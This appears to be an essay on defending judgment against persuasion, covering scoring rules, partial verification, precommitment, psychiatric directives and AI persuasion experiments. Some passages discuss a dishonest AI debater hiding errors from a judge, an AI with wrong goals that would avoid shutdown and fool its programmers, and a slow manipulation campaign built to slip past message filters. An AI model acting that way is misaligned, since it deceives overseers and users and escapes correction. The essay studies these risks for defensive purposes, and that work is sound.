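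An adviser also gets his best expected Brier score by stating the probability he believes. If he thinks an event has a 70% chance, his expected score is 0.21 if he says so, 0.25 if he exaggerates to 90%, and 0.30 if he claims certainty. But four forecasts are far too few to separate skill from luck, and the record has to include every forecast he made, for the same reason that the regulator needed to know about every study.

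Bets test sincerity more quickly. A man who is 90% sure that house prices will fall should be willing to risk $400 to win $100, since he expects to gain $50 on average. If he is only 70% sure, he expects to lose $50 and should refuse. However, a salesman who earns a $1,000 commission by seeming confident will take the bet whatever he believes, so a bet is weak evidence of sincerity unless the stake is large compared with what the bettor gains by persuading.

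The main drawback of predictions is that nobody can score a forecast about 2050 until 2050, and a good record on next year's unemployment may not carry over to questions about the next quarter century. Rare events make good forecasters even harder to identify. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. A forecaster who correctly says 1% every year has an expected Brier score of 0.0099 (lower is better), while one who says a collapse is impossible has an expected score of 0.01. Over ten years, the second forecaster has a 90% chance of a perfect record. Some other scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty on a forecast of zero, but only after the bank has collapsed.

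### When the defender can check only one fact

A defender often has time to check only part of what she hears. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, consider an employer who can interview only one of an applicant's two previous employers. Suppose his performance in each job is a score from 0 to 1, with every score equally likely, and she wants to hire him only if the two scores add up to at least 1. He knows both scores and wants the job whatever they are.

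If she ignores what he says, asks about his first job and hires him if he scored at least 1/2 there, she will make the wrong decision a quarter of the time. She does better to let him choose the job and to hire him only if he scored at least 2/3 there. The bar is higher than 1/2 because she knows he will point to his better job. She is then wrong a sixth of the time, wrongly hiring one applicant in nine and wrongly rejecting one in eighteen.

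Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule makes fewer mistakes, using what they call the L-principle. In a simple case, each job went either well or badly, and she wants applicants who did well in both. Suppose there are three applicants, one who did well in both jobs, one who did well only in the first, and one who did well only in the second. If she turns down the best applicant when he makes his case, she makes a mistake. If she hires him after checking one job, the applicant who did well only in that job could have made the same claim and passed. So the chances of a mistake with these three applicants always add up to at least 1. Even so, with two facts, the best rule keeps her overall chance of a mistake to at most a third.

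A listener should sometimes choose at random which fact to check. For example, a lawyer might claim that two witnesses contradict each other when the judge has time to question only one of them. If the lawyer knows which one, he can describe that testimony accurately and lie about the other. But if the judge makes him describe both and then tosses a coin to choose the witness, she will catch a false claim of contradiction at least half the time and never reject a true one. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, proves that a back-and-forth with a persuader helps only when the listener gains from asking unpredictable questions, because the persuader could have answered a predictable question at the start.

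Unlike the regulator facing the lobbyists, Glazer and Rubinstein's listener may not need anything to hold her to her rule. They show that the speaker has a best strategy, mixing truth and lies, against which the listener does best at every point by following her rule.

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2020), Burdea, Montero and Sefton tested this with 192 people in a laboratory. In each round, a sender saw two cards numbered 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were. The receiver wanted to accept the hand only if the cards added up to at least 11, while the sender always wanted her to accept. The receiver could see one of the cards, which she chose in one version and the sender chose in the other.

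Senders told the truth about only a fifth of their bad hands. They were typically honest about the high card and exaggerated the low one. Receivers who chose the card themselves made the right decision 78.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% when the sender chose, but the difference was not significant. Rejecting every hand would have been right 56% of the time.

Receivers could have reached 84.8% by following one version of Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, which is to check the higher claim and accept only if the sender says the hand is good, the card matches what he said, and it is at least a 7. The best response to these senders would have scored 85.3%. Receivers fell short because they checked the lower claim about a third of the time and accepted low cards that matched the sender's description. They seem to have treated catching no lie as proof that the hand was good. Even so, they earned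 significantly more with partial checking than in a version with no checking, which Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) added.

### Debate between AI systems

The receiver in the card game has to guess which claim to check, but an opponent who could see the cards would tell her. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using this idea to supervise AI. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides which one wins.

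In theory, this lets the judge assess an argument far too long to read. Suppose one system claims that an argument of a million steps is sound. It states what the argument has established by the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains the mistake. They then split that half in the same way, and so on. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check herself.

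In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges got 88% of the answers right after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges got 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because a lone persuader tends to become less informative as it improves. But the judges could check part of what they were told, because the debaters could quote the story and a program marked the quotes that really appeared in it.

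*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser assigned a random answer to defend. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped on reading questions where only the debaters had the text, but gave mixed results on tasks where everyone had the same information.

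Both experiments used models much weaker than today's, and a stronger debater might find better ways to hide an error. The main worry, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, is that a dishonest debater can build an argument out of so many plausible steps that its opponent knows the argument is wrong somewhere but can't say where. The halving procedure then fails, because it relies on the opponent to choose the half containing the error each time. So debate only partly restricts the judge to claims she can check, since she checks one step herself and trusts that the opponent would have found any other mistake.

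### Claims that no gate admits

Nobody can write a Lean proof that eating animals is wrong, and no prediction would settle whether a person survives having their mind copied. Strategic claims often can't be checked either. If an adviser says that only a first strike will prevent a war, a president who orders the strike can't find out what would have happened without it.

An argument that cannot be checked as a whole sometimes has parts that can. If a charity's fundraiser argues that $5,000 would save a child's life and that a well-paid listener therefore ought to give it, the listener can look for trials that measured how many deaths the program prevented. No trial can test the moral premise that a well-paid person ought to give the money if it would save a life.

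She could reject the claims that haven't passed a check, or suspend judgment about them. Rejecting a claim means accepting its opposite, which hasn't passed a check either, so this policy may look stricter than it is. For example, someone who rejects the claim that eating animals is wrong has concluded that it is permissible.

Bayes' rule favors suspending judgment about a claim that fails to pass a gate. As with the car seller's silence about accidents, the failure counts against the claim only if a true claim would have been more likely to pass than a false one. A missing Lean proof can therefore count against a mathematical claim. But a moral claim would lack one whether it was true or false, so the defender should keep whatever opinion of it she had before.

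Suspending judgment in this sense means keeping the probability you gave the claim before you heard the argument for it. If it meant treating the claim as a coin toss, a persuader could raise any wild idea to 50% just by mentioning it. If the president thought before the meeting that there was a 5% chance that only a first strike would prevent a war, and the adviser offers nothing checkable, the president should still put the chance at 5% afterwards.

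The two policies can also lead to different actions. A president who rejects the adviser's claim has no reason to prepare in case it is true. One who still gives it a 5% chance of being true can refuse to strike but put his forces on alert and open a line of communication with the other government. But giving the claim even that much weight makes him easier to influence. If the adviser describes a terrible enough war, a 5% chance of it might seem to justify almost anything. A president who worries about this could limit himself to steps he can later reverse when acting on claims that haven't passed a check.

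## Committing in advance to values and conduct

A president who takes only reversible steps on unchecked claims restricts his actions but not his beliefs. Such rules can deal with moral and strategic claims that no proof or forecast will settle, because people can follow the rules without settling the claims first.

A commitment has four parts: the situation that triggers it, the act it forbids or requires, the person or thing that enforces it, and the conditions under which the person may drop or revise it. Ulysses's commitment applies when his ship approaches the Sirens' island, and it forbids him to leave the mast. The ropes and the crew enforce it, and he goes free once the ship has passed the island.

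Any of the four can fail for the car buyer who waits a week before large purchases and leaves his bank card with his wife. The salesman may offer him a lease at $300 a month, which doesn't feel like a large purchase, so he doesn't think to apply the rule. He may sign a loan agreement, which doesn't require the card. His wife may come to the showroom and want the car too. The release condition, a week's wait, can be too loose, because the salesman can phone on the eighth day, or too tight, if the buyer's old car dies and he needs another to get to work.

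### Binding the act and leaving the belief free

The main choice in designing a commitment is whether to bind belief or action. Suppose a bookkeeper gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like her chief executive and wants $200,000 sent tonight. A rule against believing fraudulent calls works only if she can tell that the call is fraudulent. But if any transfer above $10,000 needs a second signature, she can't send the money on her own even if she believes the caller.

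The second rule also avoids Beddor's objection to planning to ignore evidence, since the bookkeeper never has to ignore any. She can keep learning, including about the rule. If the rule keeps holding up genuine payments, she will notice and can argue for a higher limit. If she had instead closed her mind to every argument against the rule, she would have no way of finding out that it was a bad one.

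But a persuaded person is hard to restrain. Ulysses had to be held only until his ship passed the island, whereas someone who stays convinced for months has time to look for a way around the restraint. Blocking one act also leaves the person free to help the persuader in other ways. The bookkeeper can't send the money herself, but she may tell the caller which colleague could authorize the payment.

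### Why a rule can beat judgment

In *Ethical Injunctions* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky argues for rules against doing certain things, such as murdering an innocent person who has helped you, even when they seem right. He reasons that anyone who concludes they should do such a thing is much more likely to have made a mistake than to have found an exception.

Suppose an accountant has 1,000 opportunities in her career to falsify the books, and doing so would be for the best in just one of them. She would recognize that one, but she would also wrongly conclude that she should falsify the books in 1% of the others. That makes about ten mistakes, so when she feels sure she has found an exception, she is right only about one time in eleven. A flat rule against falsifying the books would prevent those ten mistakes, though she would miss the one real exception. The rule does better unless that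 exception would do more than ten times as much good as a typical mistake does harm.

Suppose a clever client's arguments raise her error rate to 10%. She would make about a hundred mistakes, and her conviction would be right one time in 101. The case for the rule therefore gets stronger as the client becomes more persuasive, even though each of his arguments feels more like a reason to break it.

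Yudkowsky argues that the accountant can't rely on correcting for her own unreliability, because she would be making the correction with the same faulty judgment: "Who says that meta-reasoning is immune from corruption?" She would refuse without a rule if she knew she was right one time in eleven, but her estimate of her own reliability may also be wrong. His example is an unfinished AI whose goals may have gone wrong. It might have a rule that it shuts down if it ever decides it should fool its programmers. The shutdown has to be automatic, because an AI with the wrong goals would probably decide against it if it could reconsider. He says he hasn't worked out the mathematics. The accountant could also make the conclusion itself the trigger, by promising to phone her partner the moment she finds herself convinced.

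Yudkowsky adds that some acts occasionally go very badly for reasons the person deciding never thought of. If so, she will underestimate the harm a bad exception can do, and she may also overestimate the harm of keeping the rule. A priest who reported a planned murder would seem to save a life by breaking the secrecy of confession. But, as LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* points out, the murderer confesses only because he expects the priest to keep quiet, so if priests made exceptions for murder, they wouldn't hear about the murders.

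None of this shows that a rule should have no exceptions, and Yudkowsky doubts that he could endorse a rule that held regardless of what a person knew. He describes the Norwegian saboteurs who sank the ferry *Hydro* during the Second World War to keep its cargo of heavy water from the German nuclear program. A watchman discovered them and agreed to overlook their presence when they told him they were fleeing the Gestapo. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him but decided that it might endanger the mission, and only shook his hand. Eighteen people died. Yudkowsky can't bring himself to condemn what Haukelid did. The accountant's calculation depends on how rare real exceptions are, and in a war they may not be rare enough.

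### Fences against gradual change

A rule like the accountant's protects people from misjudging what they value. It is less clear how to protect someone whose values are shifting, because he may want each step when he takes it. In Scott Alexander's example, Gandhi is offered a million dollars for every pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. One pill seems harmless, and he can give the money to charity. Suppose that at any stage he would be comfortable losing another five points of reluctance, but no more. Once he has taken five pills, he is comfortable taking five more, and after twenty such rounds he has no reluctance left.

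Gandhi could take five pills if he first gave a friend his most valuable possessions, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls a limit like this a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on options that stand out. Such a limit is easier to keep if it stands out. Someone who means to stop playing a computer game at midnight has a reason to stop then, because 12:10 is no more special than any later time, and if he lets himself play until then he will probably be up all night.

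A limit fixed in advance is a good defense against a persuader who asks for a little at a time. But the friend who holds Gandhi's possessions to enforce such a limit is siding with Gandhi's original values over his later ones, and that choice needs a justification.

### Parfit's Russian nobleman

In the best-known discussion of that question, *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who is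 asking as only a later self.

The nobleman's ideals do fade, and he asks his wife for her consent. Unlike Ulysses at the mast, he is thinking clearly. If you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, she can ignore your begging because addiction clouds your judgment. But most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. On that view, the nobleman's wife is free to consent.

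Parfit suggests why she might not be. He thinks a person survives over time much as a nation does, through connections that can be strong or weak. For a person, these are mainly links of memory, character and intention. If they become weak enough, it may be more accurate to speak of two successive selves, just as historians separate medieval England from later Englands. The wife made her promise to the young man. If he no longer exists, nobody can release her from it, just as with a promise to the dead. Parfit claims that his view of identity makes her attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right.

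Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's own principles to argue against him. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves. If so, the young man had no right to sign away an inheritance that would belong to someone else, his later self. And if twenty years have made the husband a different person, they have probably changed his wife as much, in which case the woman she is now never promised anything. The husband has also kept many of his memories and traits. His wife made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him, so he should keep some right to release her from it.

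Beck's first objection is hard to answer. To explain why the later self can't cancel the arrangement, someone might separate the two selves, but the more sharply they do so, the less right the earlier self had to make the arrangement.

Even if philosophers settled the question of identity, the wife still couldn't tell from her husband's request whether he had learned something or just come to like being rich. He may, for example, have watched a neighbor's peasants receive land and lose it to moneylenders within a year. In the 1984 version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young man tells her to regard the man who asks as his "corrupted later self". The word "corrupted" wasn't in the 1973 version. By using it, the young man takes for granted that he will have changed for the worse, which is what she has to determine.

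He could have helped her by saying which changes he feared. He might have asked her to hold him to the gift if he simply wanted the money, but to release him if he could show that the peasants would end up worse off. She would still have to judge his reasons, and if he wanted the money, he would have an incentive to invent claims about moneylenders harming the peasants. Even so, this would be better than treating every change of mind as a decline in his values. The vegetarian who asked her partner to ignore any reasons she might give at fifty made the same mistake.

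### Psychiatric self-binding directives

Some people with severe mental illness bind themselves much as Ulysses did. While well, they use a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, to tell clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the person can't revoke the directive in the circumstances it covers. Gergel and Owen (2015) argue in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* that making one can be the most rational choice for someone who knows that mania will almost certainly do enormous damage.

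Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed the reasons that 565 people with the condition gave in a British survey. Of these, 82% were in favor of the directives and 12% were against. Among those in favor, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking, while 40% of those against said that their thinking when unwell is valid. This is the same dispute as in the nobleman example, but among people who have been both well and unwell. The survey probably overstates support, because only 5.6% of the people on the charity's mailing list completed it and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea.

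Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, but few people sign one. *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (Ministerie van VWS, 2024), a monitoring report funded by the Dutch health ministry, counts 250 new directives registered in 2023. Courts authorized compulsory care on the basis of a directive about three times a month that year, or in roughly one in 430 of their 15,655 decisions on authorizing such care.

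van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients, 13 professionals and one policy expert about what goes wrong. Their answers cover nearly every part of a commitment. Clinicians find it hard to decide when a directive should take effect. In a crisis, staff may not be able to get hold of the document, or may not follow it. People seldom go back and update what they wrote. Getting legal authorization is also slow, which defeats the purpose of stepping in early.

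The main attraction of a self-binding directive is that it lets doctors step in early. One patient explained that without a directive, doctors would have to wait until the patient became dangerous, which never quite happens. But stepping in early also creates the main ethical problem. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that doctors would usually enforce these contracts while the patient is most likely still legally competent. Acting early prevents more harm but overrules someone who can still make decisions, while waiting until they no longer can may mean acting after the patient's savings are gone.

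The strongest trial in this area tested something milder. In *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) recruited 394 French adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had all been compulsorily admitted in the past year. Half received a form for recording their wishes and the offer of help from a peer worker, someone who had also experienced mental illness. In that group, 54.6% completed a directive, compared with 7.1% of the others. Over the next year, 27.0% of the first group were compulsorily admitted, compared with 39.9% of the second.

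That is a large effect, and it fits earlier research. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which advance statements cut involuntary commitment by 23% and 25%. But the French directives had no formal legal framework, so the trial doesn't show what happens when people give up the right to change their minds. Clinicians following the directives also doesn't seem to explain the whole result. About 25 fewer people had a compulsory admission, but only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, and clinicians complied with 22 of those directives. Making a plan with somebody who has been through the same thing may account for much of the difference.

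### Gambling bans and cooling-off periods

Gamblers use self-binding on a much larger scale. Under self-exclusion schemes, they ask casinos or betting sites to turn them away for a set period. Sweden has had a national register, Spelpaus, since 2019. According to the Swedish Gambling Authority's *Understanding and developing the self-exclusion register Spelpaus.se* (2023), it covers every company with a Swedish license that has to register its customers, and around 110,000 people have enrolled. For *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (2023), Håkansson and Komzia surveyed 1,505 Swedes who had gambled in the past year and found that 9% had excluded themselves at some point.

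Many people who exclude themselves from gambling still gamble. In an earlier Swedish survey, 38% of self-excluded people admitted gambling, and the trade news service Vixio reports that breaches have since become more common. People who breach their exclusion typically use foreign sites that the Swedish register doesn't cover. *Self-exclusion from gambling*, which compares schemes in several countries, cites a study that followed people under lifetime bans for about six years on average and found that only 13% had not gambled at all. In a German study, 28.1% of gamblers had played gaming machines while excluded.

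These failures occur because the ban covers some operators but leaves others easy to reach online, and because venue staff often overlook people who should not be there. Even so, total abstinence is a harsh test of whether a ban helps. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes one study in which people's gambling problems had eased six months after they excluded themselves, though less so among the fifth who tried to breach the ban. People probably tend to sign up when their problems are at their worst, so some would have improved without the ban. In another study, about a third of people breached a scheme that covered many venues at once. Even weak enforcement can be useful, since those who complied did so mainly because they feared the embarrassment of being caught.

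The end of the ban is also a weak point. In *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, Swedish users reported major advantages from self-exclusion but wanted clearer obstacles to gambling again when it ended.

Cooling-off rules cover people who have made no rule for themselves. American federal rules give buyers three business days to cancel most sales that a salesperson makes in their home, but the buyer has to act or the sale stands. If 40 of 100 buyers have second thoughts and only 10 do the paperwork, the other 30 keep a purchase they don't want. Under the car buyer's private rule, by contrast, there is no sale unless he goes back to the showroom. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that have to offer a cooling-off period and found that customers hardly ever cancel. The rule may make salespeople behave better,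 but it is at least as likely that it does very little.

### Constitutions

In 1979, Jon Elster took roughly the view that a constitution is a way for a nation to bind itself. Voters who know that they may want to silence their critics in a crisis can, while they are calm, put free speech beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. By the time he wrote *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster had come to doubt this view. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others, and Elster decided that this was closer to the truth. The delegates who win a vote at a constitutional convention are often binding the delegates who lost, or people not yet born. A society also has nobody outside it to enforce the commitment.

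In a grim example, the American constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and a separate clause prohibited amending that provision before then. The enslaved people who suffered most from this commitment had no part in making it.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron developed the objection in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He imagines a woman who has long been torn about religion and settles on a firm faith in a personal God. She locks up her theology books and gives a friend the key, telling him never to return it. Some months later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. If the friend refused, he would be taking one side of the woman's argument with herself. A drunk whose friend withholds his car keys would want that when sober, but the woman is clear-headed both when she gives up the key and when she asks for it back.

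Waldron thinks constitutional rights are more like the library than the car. People disagree in good faith about what free speech requires, and they disagreed when they adopted the clause that protects it. When the clause blocks a later majority that has reached a different view, an earlier group is overruling other people, not protecting itself from the Sirens. Judges also aren't much like Ulysses' ropes, because they have to interpret the clause, and they settle their disagreements about it by voting.

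This is convincing for contested rights, but less so for rules about how a majority gets and keeps power. A governing party that wants to postpone the next election has an obvious interest in the answer, so it does resemble the drunk asking for his keys. Its opponents have good reason to want a rule made before the party took office.

Countries also differ in how easily they let later majorities undo a constitutional commitment. Germany's Basic Law forbids amending the principle of human dignity, which comes close to lock-in, a state in which values can no longer change for a very long time. Sweden lets parliament amend the constitution by passing the same text twice with a general election in between. Waldron's objection has much less force against the Swedish rule, because a later majority can still get its way if it lasts through an election.

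## Limiting contact with the persuader

Constitutions and cooling-off periods restrain people after a persuader has reached them. A defender can also act earlier by limiting how many messages the persuader sends, how long they are, how quickly they arrive, or what form they take.

Suppose a town councilor must vote on a new shopping center, and the developer wants to take her to lunch every week until the vote. She instead agrees only to read one two-page letter, which he must send ten days beforehand. This limits him to perhaps ten points instead of a hundred. If each point takes her half an hour to check, she can check all ten in five hours, while a hundred would take more than a week of full-time work.

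She doesn't need to know whether he is honest, and she still hears part of his case. How well this defense works depends on how much a limit reduces persuasion. The best evidence on that comes from a contest between AI and expert human persuaders.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

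The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people and 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. There were also 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Except for the ordinary people, who could earn a £10 bonus, each group competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat all of them:

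| Human persuaders | Points of agreement gained, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children asked people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p compared with the control group, while the AI raised it by 21p.

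Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. The researchers therefore tested the coached debaters alongside a restricted AI, whose replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds. The AI's 4.1-point lead fell to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

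A defender, though, cares less about whether the AI beats a debater than about how far it moves her. The restricted AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, compared with about 14 for the unrestricted one. The restriction cut the AI's output by more than four-fifths, from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350 (words per reply multiplied by replies per conversation), but reduced its persuasive effect by only about 30%.

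The number of factual claims fell too, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, but each extra claim added less than the one before. The difference between the two versions of the AI implies that each halving of the number of claims reduces the AI's effect by about 2.6 points. At that rate, the defender would have to limit the AI to about six claims to halve its effect. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that a limit has to be severe to reduce persuasion much.

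*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also linked persuasion to the amount of information an AI supplied. In that study, the researchers assigned the AI's instructions at random, which makes it more likely that the information itself caused the persuasion.

The restricted AI was both briefer and slower, so the experiment can't show whether a defender should ask for shorter messages or longer pauses. The pauses added up to about ten minutes per conversation, which may have helped people think of objections. But opinions that people adopt without much thought usually fade faster, and the unrestricted AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders', which is slight evidence against that possibility. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3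 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

Because of this fading, a person who puts off a decision for that long would face only about a seventh of the AI's original effect, provided they don't talk to the AI again in the meantime.

Rationing also left people feeling they had learned noticeably less from the AI. They were also poor at judging which claims to accept. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the persuader said was inaccurate.

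The result also doesn't show that the same limit would work as well against a stronger model. A length limit forces a persuader to select its claims, and a stronger model may be better at this. If a future system could pick the twelve claims most likely to persuade a particular reader, the limit would reduce its persuasiveness less than it did for these models. The experiments also tested only text exchanges between strangers.

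### Contact outside the laboratory

These experiments don't test Mercier's point that a persuader first has to get people's attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls such set-ups contrived and gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have achieved outside the lab. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Most people already limit contact with strangers by ignoring them, and only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if each voter who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across all those targeted would have been about 0.2 points.

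People who avoid persuaders still talk to the chatbot they use every day, which could slip arguments into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who first used a specially built chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

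Lack of contact explains part of the difference, since 40% of the first group never saw basic income mentioned. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even those who did receive the arguments moved by only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The messages were brief, typically about 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. (Some of the gap may be fading, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended.)

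A defender should worry most about sustained conversation on a single subject. A few passing remarks had very little effect, but the restricted AI in the British experiments kept most of its effect while writing about 350 words, all on one policy.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday, though for only four weeks. Some used a version that the researchers had made warmer and more eager to form a relationship. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Sadness at parting still grew over the month, and grew faster with the warm versions, though most of the increase came in the last week, when people were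 about to lose access.

These conversations were already short, so a daily time limit doesn't stop attachment from growing. It is less clear whether attachment makes people easier to persuade. In the American experiment, people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand changed their views more than those who hadn't, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The most important experiment here would have people talk for a year to an AI they are fond of before it starts trying to persuade them, but nobody has run it yet.

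### What people avoid when left to themselves

Anyone who limits contact has to choose what to leave out, and people often base that choice on how they expect to feel. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, in *Information Avoidance*, review evidence that people avoid information even when it is useful and free, though by Good's theorem a perfect reasoner would never expect free information to leave them worse off. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes people as weighing, and misjudging, whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding.

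After East Germany's secret police files became public, about 40% of adult citizens believed there was a file on them, and more than half of those never read it. *Uncertainty about paternity*, which recounts this research, says that some feared finding out that a friend or relative had informed on them. Not reading the file can be sensible, because a man of seventy who learns that his late brother spied on him can't do much about it.

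Avoidance is harder to defend when the information would change what someone does. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test, according to research cited in *Subjective functions* (2025). The disease has no cure, but a test result can affect decisions about children and savings. In *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions*, researchers recorded which pieces of evidence about vaccines participants opened, and linked refusing a vaccine to leaving the evidence unread. Some of those who refused may have already decided and seen no point in looking, in which case avoidance protected that decision.

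Other kinds of avoidance improve judgment. *Embodied Irrationality?* gives the example of academic reviewers who don't learn who wrote the paper they are judging. *Citizens Versus the Internet* argues for deliberate ignorance as a defense against large amounts of distracting material. For example, the Chinese government posts an estimated 448 million social media comments a year to draw attention away from real problems, and a reader who skips them all loses almost nothing.

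The reviewer gives up seeing the author's name whether it would have raised or lowered her opinion of the paper. By contrast, in a study that *Subjective functions* also cites, people tended to avoid information about their own intelligence or attractiveness after a hint that the news would be bad. An exposure limit is more likely to protect judgment if the defender sets it before knowing which view the information supports. Comfort is a particularly bad guide to which persuaders to avoid, because a good salesman is usually more pleasant to talk to than a doctor with test results.

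### Separating deliberation from competition

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a much more ambitious defense, in which AI systems would protect people from outside pressure while they work out what they want. He distinguishes deliberation, which includes learning about the world and resolving disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition favors ideas that spread well or help people win, whether or not anyone would accept them after careful thought. Christiano expects AI to make competition faster and more complicated, and fears that it will change human values in ways people don't want.

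Christiano suggests that two rivals, Alice and Bob, could each have an AI system compete on their behalf. The systems would earn money, defend their owners and gather influence, while Alice and Bob took as long as they liked to decide how to use that influence. They could instead agree to stop competing until they had thought things through, but this would mean halting economic development as well as war. Delegating works only if the systems do what their owners want and are good enough at it to shield them from the conflict.

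Christiano himself sees a problem with the plan, which is that persuasion is part of both activities. Alice needs to talk to Bob to learn what he knows and to settle their differences, but every conversation gives him a chance to manipulate her. The possibility of manipulation also gives both of them an incentive to become smarter as fast as possible, perhaps by relying on AI systems they have no good reason to trust.

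He imagines that people would ignore messages from strangers, and that automated systems would read the rest first and warn of their likely effects. Senders might have to pay a deposit, which they would lose if a message proved harmful. He thinks filtering is feasible because an attacker has to predict that a message will mislead its reader, and an equally capable defender could make the same prediction.

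Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked how this would work against a slow attack. Suppose someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano about ethics, over years if necessary, until he adopts a particular ideology, without setting off his filters. Each message might be something an honest person could say. Christiano replied that if the errors were consistently in the same direction, the filter would eventually detect the pattern.

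That requires the filter to recognize an error in moral philosophy. Without that ability, it can detect only that the messages lean one way. If honest remarks were equally likely to lean toward the ideology or away from it, ten in a row would lean toward it by chance in about one conversation in a thousand. But a sincere believer's remarks would also lean toward it all ten times. Christiano accepts that a filter may be unable to tell manipulation from sound argument when the right answer depends on knowledge that other people have and the defender lacks. Dai adds that if filters block surprising opinions, moral progress will depend on what the filters' designers expected people to think.

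Alice and Bob could also separate and think alone, possibly for a very long time. Christiano points out that they may then find it hard to come back together, because either could have decided in the meantime to deceive the other. Dai has a similar worry about a whole society. If persuasion becomes powerful enough, small groups whose members trust one another could still deliberate, but mutual mistrust would stop them from sharing what they learned with everyone else. A mathematical discovery could still spread because outsiders could check the proof, but a moral discovery probably couldn't.

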